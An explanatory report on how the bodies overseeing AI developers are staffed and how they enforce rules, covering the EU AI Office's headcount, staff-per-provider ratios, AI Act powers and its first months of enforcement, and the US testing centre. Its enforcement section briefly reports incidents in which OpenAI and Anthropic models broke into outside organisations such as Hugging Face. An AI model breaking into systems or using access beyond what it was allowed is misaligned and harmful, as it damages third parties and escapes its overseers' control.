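# Staffing and Enforcement Style of the Bodies That Oversee AI Developers

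## What regulators' staff do, and three ways of enforcing rules

Governments have begun to write safety and transparency rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and have given public authorities the job of checking whether the companies follow them. Such an authority is an oversight body, whether or not it can punish companies. The best-known one in the European Union is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for the most versatile AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Most of these bodies are small. Regulators of banks, factories, power stations and rivers have dealt for decades with the question of whether a regulator with few staff treats firms differently from one with many. Answering it requires clear terms, because people who compare regulators often count different staff, divide the count by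 different things, and use the word "style" for two separate decisions.

### Who does the enforcing

In *Regulatory Monitors*, Van Loo (2019) compares regulators' front-line staff to police officers on patrol. These staff decide when and how to enforce the law, and they include engineers at the US Environmental Protection Agency, examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

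An inspector is a public employee who checks whether firms comply with rules. Inspectors may walk through a plant, take samples, read logs, or ask an engineer to explain an odd reading. In banking, they are called examiners and spend more of their time on loan files. Some inspectors visit a firm for a day. Others follow one firm for years, with the power to demand information and discretion over how to respond. Regulators call this supervision. Auditors also check firms against a standard, but they work outside government and are often paid by the firm they audit.

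Case lawyers usually become involved later, when an inspector has found a fault that the firm disputes or will not correct. They judge whether the evidence would hold up, draft the order or charge, negotiate a settlement, and argue the case if it reaches court. *Regulatory Monitors* treats inspectors and lawyers in the same agency both as teams and as rivals who review each other's work.

Detecting violations is itself difficult. In *Policing of Organizational Life* (1983), the sociologist Albert Reiss listed four methods for detecting violations by organisations: inspection, surveillance, audit and investigation. He observed that organisations can rearrange their activities to hide a breach, and that the victims may not be sure one has occurred. Lawful businesses do have to account for their activities, however, which gives inspectors documents to examine.

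An agency's total headcount includes many people who do none of this. They write policy, run the computers, answer the press or organise conferences. The AI Office, for example, produces codes of practice, guidelines and communications as well as enforcing rules, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. An official who spends the year drafting a code of practice adds to the headcount but examines nobody. The total can also understate a regulator's capacity, because a regulator may draw on people it does not employ. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities.

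### The staffing ratio

A staffing ratio divides a regulator's enforcement staff by the number of firms, sites or models they must cover. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which of these to count.

A hypothetical authority has 60 employees, 12 of whom examine firms or prepare cases, and oversees four AI developers. It has three enforcement staff per firm, though using total headcount would give fifteen. If the four firms together run 24 sites, release 40 models or major updates a year, and take in $120 billion in revenue, the authority has 0.5 enforcement staff per site, 0.3 per release and 0.1 per billion dollars of revenue.

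A city food inspectorate, also invented, has twelve inspectors for 600 restaurants, each with a million dollars in revenue. It has 0.02 inspectors per firm, so the AI authority looks 150 times better staffed. But the food inspectorate has 20 inspectors per billion dollars of revenue, which makes it look 200 times better staffed than the AI authority. Both calculations are correct. Counting firms makes sense when the work consists of knowing an organisation and its managers, and counting sites makes sense when an inspector has to be physically present. Counting releases makes sense if each new product needs its own examination. Revenue roughly indicates how many lawyers and specialists a firm can send to argue with the regulator.

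These denominators also grow at different speeds. If the four developers double their releases next year, the authority will still have three people per firm but only 0.15 per release, so its inspectors will have twice as many releases to cover.

Reiss (1984), in *Organizations as Victims & Violators*, a report for the US National Institute of Justice, noted that calculating a rate of violation requires a count of organisations, which depends on what is treated as a single organisation. Counting school systems, schools, or both gives three different numbers. A technology group with a dozen subsidiaries could likewise count as one organisation or many. Lawmakers sometimes settle part of the question by exempting small organisations, as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 did, in Reiss's example, for employers of 24 or fewer people. The usual reasons are that compliance is a heavy burden for small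 organisations, that each adds little to the total harm, and that checking them costs too much for what it achieves. Such an exemption also improves the regulator's staffing ratio without any new hiring.

### Cooperation, deterrence, and when to look

Three enforcement styles from the literature on regulation are relevant here. In reactive enforcement, a regulator acts only after a complaint, report or incident, whereas a proactive regulator chooses whom to examine on its own initiative. Cooperative enforcement seeks compliance through advice, negotiation and time to correct faults. Deterrence-based enforcement uses penalties to discourage violations.

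The contrast between cooperation and deterrence took its modern form in the early 1980s, when Reiss distinguished compliance systems from deterrence systems. In a compliance system, officials try to get firms to obey the law without having to catch and penalise anyone, by offering incentives or threatening a penalty unless the firm acts. In a deterrence system, they detect a violation, establish who is responsible, and impose a penalty to discourage the violator and others from breaking the law.

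Both systems have penalties, but Reiss explains that they mean different things in each. Officials in a compliance system ordinarily suspend a penalty once the firm has shown that it has put things right, and they have failed if they have to levy it. In a deterrence system, a levied penalty is a mark of success. Compliance officials therefore measure their work by the number of organisations in compliance, while deterrence officials count violations detected and violators punished. Compliance inspectors also look for technical violations that have not yet hurt anyone, such as an emergency exit sign that does not light up, whereas deterrence is mainly a response to harm that someone has already done.

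Keith Hawkins described much the same contrast in *Environment and enforcement* (1984), based on 30 months of fieldwork with water pollution control officers in Britain. He called one approach a compliance strategy, which is "conciliatory" and relies on bargaining. He called the other a sanctioning strategy, which is "accusatory and adversarial", with officers asking mainly whether someone has broken the law and whether they can detect the offender. The formal law was severe, with criminal penalties and strict liability, meaning that a polluter was liable whatever its intentions. The officers nonetheless treated prosecution as a last resort and spent their time negotiating.

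*Compliance Without Coercion* (Reiss 1985), a review of Hawkins's book, points out that the officers won cooperation on English rivers partly by bluffing. They exaggerated to polluters both the likelihood and the severity of penalties, because the real penalties were light and the legal machinery slow, and a polluter who knew the true odds might well have preferred to go on polluting. Reiss thought lawmakers should give enforcement staff adequate means so that they need not misrepresent their powers.

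Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made the best-known case for the gentler approach in *Going by the Book* (1982). Drawing on interviews with American officials and regulated businesses, they argued that the most successful regulation comes from applying rules flexibly, and that applying them legalistically breeds "regulatory unreasonableness". *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* places them and Hawkins in one cooperative camp, which it describes as assuming that people are willing to obey legitimate laws, so that officials need reasonableness and persuasion more than coercion. The deterrence approach assumes instead that a would-be violator weighs the gain against the likely penalty. Much of the disagreement is about which description fits the firms in question. Under the enforcement pyramid, regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if a firm does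 not respond, partly so that they don't have to know in advance which description fits.

Cooperative enforcement is narrower than Reiss's compliance system. Customs officers secure compliance with hardly any bargaining by holding goods until the importer pays the duty. Reiss used this example to warn against treating compliance and negotiation as the same thing.

Reactive enforcement describes when a regulator looks, so it is not a point on the scale from cooperation to deterrence, which describes what the regulator does with what it finds. Reiss treated these as separate questions. He thought deterrence systems mostly wait for reports and compliance systems mostly go looking, but he also noted that most systems of law enforcement do some of each. In everyday life, people who wait for reports may respond with either cooperation or deterrence, and so may people who go looking.

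| | The regulator negotiates | The regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **It looks after a complaint** | A diner reports a dirty kitchen. The health inspector visits and gives the owner two weeks to clean it. | A resident reports a van dumping rubbish. The council traces the driver and fines him. |
| **It looks on its own initiative** | A car comes in for its yearly safety test. The tester finds worn brakes and sets a date for a second test. | A parking warden walks a daily round and tickets every car that has overstayed. |

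A regulator that waits for complaints can still be punitive. People tend to forget this combination, shown in the top right cell, because waiting for complaints sounds passive and therefore mild. Reiss cites 1980 research by Shapiro, who found negotiation relatively uncommon in US securities regulation, and Reiss suggests that this is perhaps partly because the work is reactive. Maniloff and Kaffine (2021) examined Colorado's regulatory records and found that inspections prompted by a member of the public were at least as likely to lead to regulatory action as scheduled inspections. Regulatory action need not mean a fine, so the finding does not prove that the officials were punitive, but it is evidence against the idea that they went easy on the firms. The officials also did not step up inspections of other assets belonging to the firm that had drawn the complaint.

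A reactive regulator risks looking in the wrong places. Grittner and Johnson (2020), writing about workplace safety, note that complaint-driven enforcement depends on workers who are able and willing to complain to a federal agency. Fear of retaliation, lack of information and weak bargaining power all discourage them. If those conditions are concentrated where work is dangerous, inspectors will miss the sites that need them most. The same concern applies to any industry where the people who see a fault rely for their income on the firm that caused it.

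### How many AI developers there are to oversee

AI companies fall into tiers of very unequal size, and the counts for them are orders of magnitude only.

At the top are the frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as highly capable general-purpose ones that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems, so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of this tier. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of such models before release, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini 1 as examples. It put the cost of training one at around a hundred million dollars and growing, which is prohibitive for most firms. Those three models are long out of date, but still only a handful of companies can afford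 to compete at this level.

The next group is the providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. There are probably dozens of these providers, including the frontier developers. Marcelin mentions OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Large 3 from the French company Mistral. Providers of some GPAI models have extra duties, such as model evaluation and risk assessment, because the law regards those models as posing systemic risks, for instance to democratic processes or to public and economic security. A model falls into this class when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it, so the Commission has some control over how many models its AI Office must watch most closely.

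The largest tier consists of the many firms that build on these models, such as a bank with a chatbot, a recruiter that filters applications, or a small company that sells summaries of medical notes. One product can involve several of them, since the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems bind providers, deployers, importers and distributors. In the EU, national authorities, not the AI Office, enforce most of these rules. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate those authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for eight of the 27. In the other countries, an outsider could not easily have found the office whose staff should be counted in the ratio.

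If the invented authority with twelve enforcement staff covered each tier in turn, it would have three people per firm for four frontier developers, 0.3 for forty model providers, and 0.003 for four thousand firms building on the models. It therefore means little to say that an AI regulator has too few people, or enough, without naming the tier. Legislation can also change which systems a regulator oversees. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would put two more groups of AI systems under the AI Office: those integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, and those whose maker also supplies the underlying GPAI model. This would immediately increase the denominator of the AI Office's staff-to-firm ratio, whatever happened to its staff.

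The number of firms a regulator oversees affects how it deals with them, as well as how thinly its staff are spread. Reiss gave the example of car emissions in the United States. Officials at first regulated a small number of manufacturers, and negotiated with them over the method, timing and cost of controls. Once responsibility extended to individual owners, there were far too many cars for bargaining, so officials relied on testing lines, which left owners little to discuss. Reiss expected regulators to negotiate when the regulated parties are few, officials know who they are, and the relationship can continue. Frontier AI developers fit that description closely, unlike the thousands of firms that build on their models.

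Schuett and colleagues note that broad principles take more resources to enforce than specific rules, because someone has to judge whether a company's own safety practice is good enough. They still recommend that regulators of frontier AI begin mainly with principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up their own capacity. If a regulator takes this advice, one frontier developer may need more staff time than a hundred firms that follow a checklist, and even three enforcement staff per firm could be too few.

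## The EU AI Office: its staff and its first months of enforcement

The EU AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, days before the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. About half worked in the two units that deal with those providers. Published staff counts for the Office range from about 30 to more than 140 because they come from different months and some include only one unit.

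### Headcount, 2024 to 2026

Commission officials first estimated that the Office would need about 100 people, with 20 transferred from within the Commission and 80 recruited from elsewhere, according to minutes of a meeting with diplomats reported by Euronews (2024). They had not counted on any extra money in the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027. By May 2024, the plan was to have more than 140 staff when the Office started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

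The Office took much longer than that to reach 140. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the European Business Review that it had only around 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act. It had more than 125 by September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year.

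In 2026 a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* a few months before the enforcement powers took effect.

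Two slightly lower figures for the safety unit appeared in the last week of July 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cited a Commission official's count of 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The gap between "over 40" and 36 could reflect departures, unfilled posts or a different way of counting. The official's breakdown is the best basis for a ratio because it covers both units on the same date.

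An Associated Press report of 31 July, which ABC News carried as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), described the Office as expanding by an additional 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These posts are separate from the 38 people already in the safety unit, and Soares found that the Commission had only proposed them. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so they should not be counted in the 2026 headcount. The Office had earlier wanted 53 more people, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test AI systems under official supervision.

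### Staff per provider

Two of the Office's other four teams, one for excellence in AI and robotics and one for "AI for Societal Good", have little to do with checking firms. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit handle enforcement against AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, but that the division of work between the two is unclear. Together the units have 72 people. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which is about the size of either unit alone. Seventy-two is probably too high a count of inspectors and case lawyers, since some of these people also write guidelines, and 35 may be too low, since testing a model is part of enforcing the rules on it.

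The number of providers is also uncertain. The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026, so there are at least that many. The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined, and the figure of five is only an illustration.

| Staff counted | Number | Staff per firm, 30 providers | Staff per firm, 5 frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Office | 145 | 4.8 | 29.0 |
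| Compliance and safety units | 72 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Safety unit only | 38 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Both units plus the 38 proposed posts | 110 | 3.7 | 22.0 |

Two staff per firm would be a high ratio for most regulators, and fourteen would be very high. But the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which became law in 2026, extended the Office's oversight from models to some AI systems as well. A provider with one model and a dozen products built on it therefore counts once in the table but creates many times the work.

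Gardhouse and colleagues compare the Office with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR employs about 30 people and focuses almost entirely on the risks of models acting as agents. The Office's safety unit is only slightly larger, with 38 people, and also covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But METR does much of its own testing, whereas the AI Act makes providers do the testing and leaves the Office to check their work, which takes far fewer people.

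Others have proposed larger numbers. Voss wanted at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone. The independent experts who led the drafting of the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, proposed 100 in the safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. That would be more than double the present 72, and the 38 proposed posts would close less than half of the gap.

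Christoph reports Pour Demain's total without the calculation behind it, and Gardhouse and colleagues do the same for the Code drafters' figures. Neither source shows how many models, hours per model or investigations a year the estimates are based on. If 160 people covered 30 providers, each provider would have 5.3. If they worked only on five frontier developers, each would have 32, about as many people as METR employs. Whether 160 is modest or excessive depends on which of these jobs the Office is supposed to do, so the figure is better evidence that informed observers think the Office is too small than of how large it should be.

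### Pay and recruitment

Low pay is only part of the Office's hiring problem. Transformer reported in September 2025 that recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low taxes for EU staff. Technical workers at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. The Commission's rigid pay scales give managers little room to offer a specialist more. The Office's total budget was €46.5 million, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

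Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Staff must be EU citizens, and managers also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this pressure more likely reflected an unspoken political wish than a written rule. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that there were few European AI specialists and that many of them preferred the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. At least two of the Office's staff left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

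The Office has still made some strong appointments. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted researchers from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK institute. Senior posts took longer to fill. In September 2025 the safety unit still had no head, and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission not to appoint an insider as adviser, because the adviser would influence later hiring and a weak choice would put off other scientists. The Commission eventually chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. It announced his appointment in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), days before the enforcement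 powers took effect.

Outside experts supply some of what the Office lacks. The scientific panel has 60 independent members, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, the Office has also invited bids for technical help with safety evaluations, and one part of the contract covers AI agents. Officials still have to decide what the contractors test and whether the results show a breach.

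### The powers, step by step

The AI Act's obligations for GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The extra duties for models with systemic risk include protecting them from cyberattack and reporting serious incidents.

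The Office receives much of the relevant information without having to request it. Providers must notify the Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. Under the Code of Practice, they also submit a framework for managing risks, and then a report on each model around the time of its release. Gardhouse and colleagues also list four outside channels: alerts from the scientific panel, reports from whistleblowers, complaints from citizens, and complaints from companies that build on a model.

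If officials want more information, they begin by requesting it under Article 91 of the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

When the answers are insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Christoph notes that before demanding access, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to learn about its internal tests and safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a separate regulation sets the detailed procedure, including the technical means of access and the selection of experts, and entered into force on 10 August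 2026, eight days after the powers did.

The third step is corrective action under Article 93. The Commission can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials may again begin with a dialogue. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities have long settled cases similarly, without formally finding that the company broke the law.

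A provider that has acted intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million ceiling applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of a year's revenue.

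Lawyers disagree about the penalty for ignoring a request for information. Christoph gives the maximum as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while a legal summary on Mondaq applies the full 3% or €15 million. Mondaq's reading fits Article 101, which covers fines for GPAI providers, and the lower figure appears to belong to a separate rule about misleading information from providers of AI systems. The difference matters for a small regulator because, if a provider could limit its fine by refusing to answer, the Office would need the withheld evidence to prove the underlying breach.

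The Commission can fine a company for refusing to cooperate but cannot use force, so it also depends on national authorities for coercive measures on their territory.

### Conduct from August to December 2026

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the Office promised to "work closely with providers", especially those that had signed the Code, EUbusiness reported. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, called supervision in that period "very cooperative". Just before enforcement began, a Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

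The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

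One group of requests concerned the safety and security of models, independent evaluation, and how providers monitor their models once customers are using them. According to Mondaq, the other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Officials asked these companies for the missing summaries and for an account of how they complied with EU copyright law. Borak, however, gives more than 30 as the total for all the requests, so the size of each group is uncertain.

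The document was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. According to Mondaq, model providers must answer and can be punished for ignoring the request. Mätzler inferred from the questions that the Office expected providers to have used the previous year to prepare their documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or show that they complied in some other way.

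Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and that a request does not imply a breach. Virkkunen then named two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, at a summit in Dublin. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, the requests concerned incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These subjects match the August safety questions, so the October reports probably identify recipients of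 the first requests rather than describe a new round.

Press and legal accounts up to early December mention no evaluation, corrective measure or fine against a GPAI provider under the new powers. The Commission was also using an older law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It opened an investigation of X over its Grok chatbot under that law in January, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 2 December, when the AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps took effect, it sent questions about such apps to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

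The Office was partly proactive in choosing when to question companies. Officials sent the copyright requests to companies that had neither published summaries nor come forward to talk, which they could identify without a complaint. The safety questions are harder to classify. Officials sent them after the hacking incidents, and Euronews directly linked those incidents to the questions OpenAI and Anthropic received, so that part of the work was reactive. But Mätzler reports that all providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so officials were also looking at companies that had not reported an attack.

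Up to December, the Office was cooperative and kept penalties in reserve. It asked questions, reviewed the answers and kept talking. It also applied something close to an enforcement pyramid, since it sent formal copyright requests to firms that had stayed away from informal talks. Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines provide for this kind of difference in treatment. Signatories of the Code receive more trust, and companies that have not signed can expect more requests and more detailed questions. Meta has not signed the Code, and X signed only its safety and security chapter.

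This approach also suits a small staff, because a request takes little time to send and the company has to collect the evidence. Reading the replies takes longer. If the 34 people in the compliance unit did nothing else, each would have about one company's file to read.

### The dispute over early penalties

Just before the powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations published an open letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, an AI research centre at the University of Pavia. They argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to concentrate their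 few staff on the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. She said they could start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible accident yet.

One argument for dialogue is that the Office's officials are still learning how providers test their models and need engineers to speak openly. Companies tend to send lawyers instead once a fine looks likely. Binding commitments can also reduce a risk sooner than a penalty that a company contests in court for years. Some cases would also be legally difficult. Experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's hacking incidents, and losing the first case would damage the Office more than a slow start.

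Experience with the Digital Services Act partly supports both sides. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph notes that none of those early cases produced a fine in the first year, yet platforms began to take the law more seriously once officials demanded information and published preliminary findings. That suggests prompt formal action matters more at first than fines. But the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience in competition cases, so its threats were easier to believe.

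Fining an American company also carries political risk. Shortly before its AI powers began, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, another EU technology law. US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". In September 2025 he had already threatened tariffs and export controls against countries that regulate US technology firms. AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025) asked the Commission to stand firm. Most frontier developers are American, so almost any large AI fine would provoke the same response from Trump. The Google fine shows that this pressure does not always stop the Commission, although in that case it could rely on a much older body of competition law.

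The two sides are closer than they sound. The letter asks for penalties in appropriate cases, and the Commission, though it prefers dialogue, has already sent formal requests to dozens of companies. They would disagree about how to treat a provider that gives an inadequate answer. If the Office responds with another round of questions, other providers will learn that they can delay without penalty, and Touzet will have been right about the first months. The replies are confidential, so outsiders may not find out for some time whether any provider has given an inadequate answer.

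### National authorities

Far less information exists about the staff of the national authorities, which enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. Governments had to report these authorities' funding and staffing to the Commission by 2 August 2025 and must do so every two years (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). Many governments were late in choosing the authorities, whose staffing was still unsettled in 2026.

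Germany's draft law of September 2025 planned 100 full-time posts, more than the AI Office has in its compliance and safety units combined, but the German staff would oversee companies across a whole economy, run a regulatory sandbox and operate an advice desk. Poland chose a new commission, KRiBSI, with members from the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms regulators. After budget pressure, a February 2026 draft placed the unit that would handle the commission's daily enforcement inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*.

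The AI Omnibus gave national authorities more time by postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. But since August 2026 they have had to enforce the bans on certain AI practices and the new transparency rules. National governments are also recruiting from the same small pool of specialists as the AI Office, so when a member state does hire its inspectors, the Office may lose staff or candidates.

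## Oversight of AI developers in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government institute that tests frontier models but cannot order a developer to change anything. The officials who can investigate and punish developers work in trade, consumer protection and state justice departments, where AI is one subject among many. This makes a staffing ratio harder to calculate than for the EU's AI Office, because the technical experts and the enforcement officials work for different bodies.

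### The federal testing centre

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the US Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after President Trump began calling the technology "super intelligence". It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and doesn't punish companies.

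Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described the centre in November as "tiny", without giving a headcount. Its budget allows a rough estimate. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also counts a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings the annual total to about $15 million. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and $15 million for 43, if the centre bought no computing power and hired no contractors. Staff on loan from other agencies would add to the number.

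The AI Office's safety unit, with 38 people, is about the same size. CAISSI works with at least five developers, which Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. With 29 people, it would have about six per firm.

These people test models but have no power to inspect. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the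 model's underlying capabilities. Few inspectors in any industry get such early access, but the centre has it only because the companies agree. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at those companies or in the federal government has to act on its findings.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days into the job, reportedly after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

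CAISSI's independence became less certain in the autumn. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which is plausible, since people have long complained that it lacks both.

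Almost everyone who has commented on the budget thinks it is too small. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

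The Institute for Progress published a calculation that puts the centre's cost at $84 million. Four lines of work, including building tests and running them on new models, account for $52 million, and managers, support staff, contractors and computing make up the rest. A minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million. The estimate covers the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, which are mostly about informing the government. The plan does not include checking whether companies obey rules, so even $84 million would not fund an inspectorate.

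### Export controls, a voluntary accord and an FTC inquiry

The Commerce Department has strong powers over AI developers, but they come from export law and belong to a different part of the department. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department invoked national security to use those powers against Anthropic, which had to cut off access to its latest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI at about the same time to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation.

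The testing centre had a peripheral role in these events. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. The motive is disputed. The Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, traces the restrictions to a quarrel involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. If that account is right, the episode reveals more about how much pressure the government can apply to a developer than about how it oversees safety.

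In September the administration tried a gentler method, a voluntary White House accord between Trump and the heads of leading AI companies. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the companies will work with independent auditors and try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

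Days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, said in October that the government would not "just sit around" waiting for companies to report that they had done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports his idea that outside auditors could inform company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and bring enforcement cases. He did not say which officials would do this. The force's mission is to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it may find it awkward to slow down a leading company.

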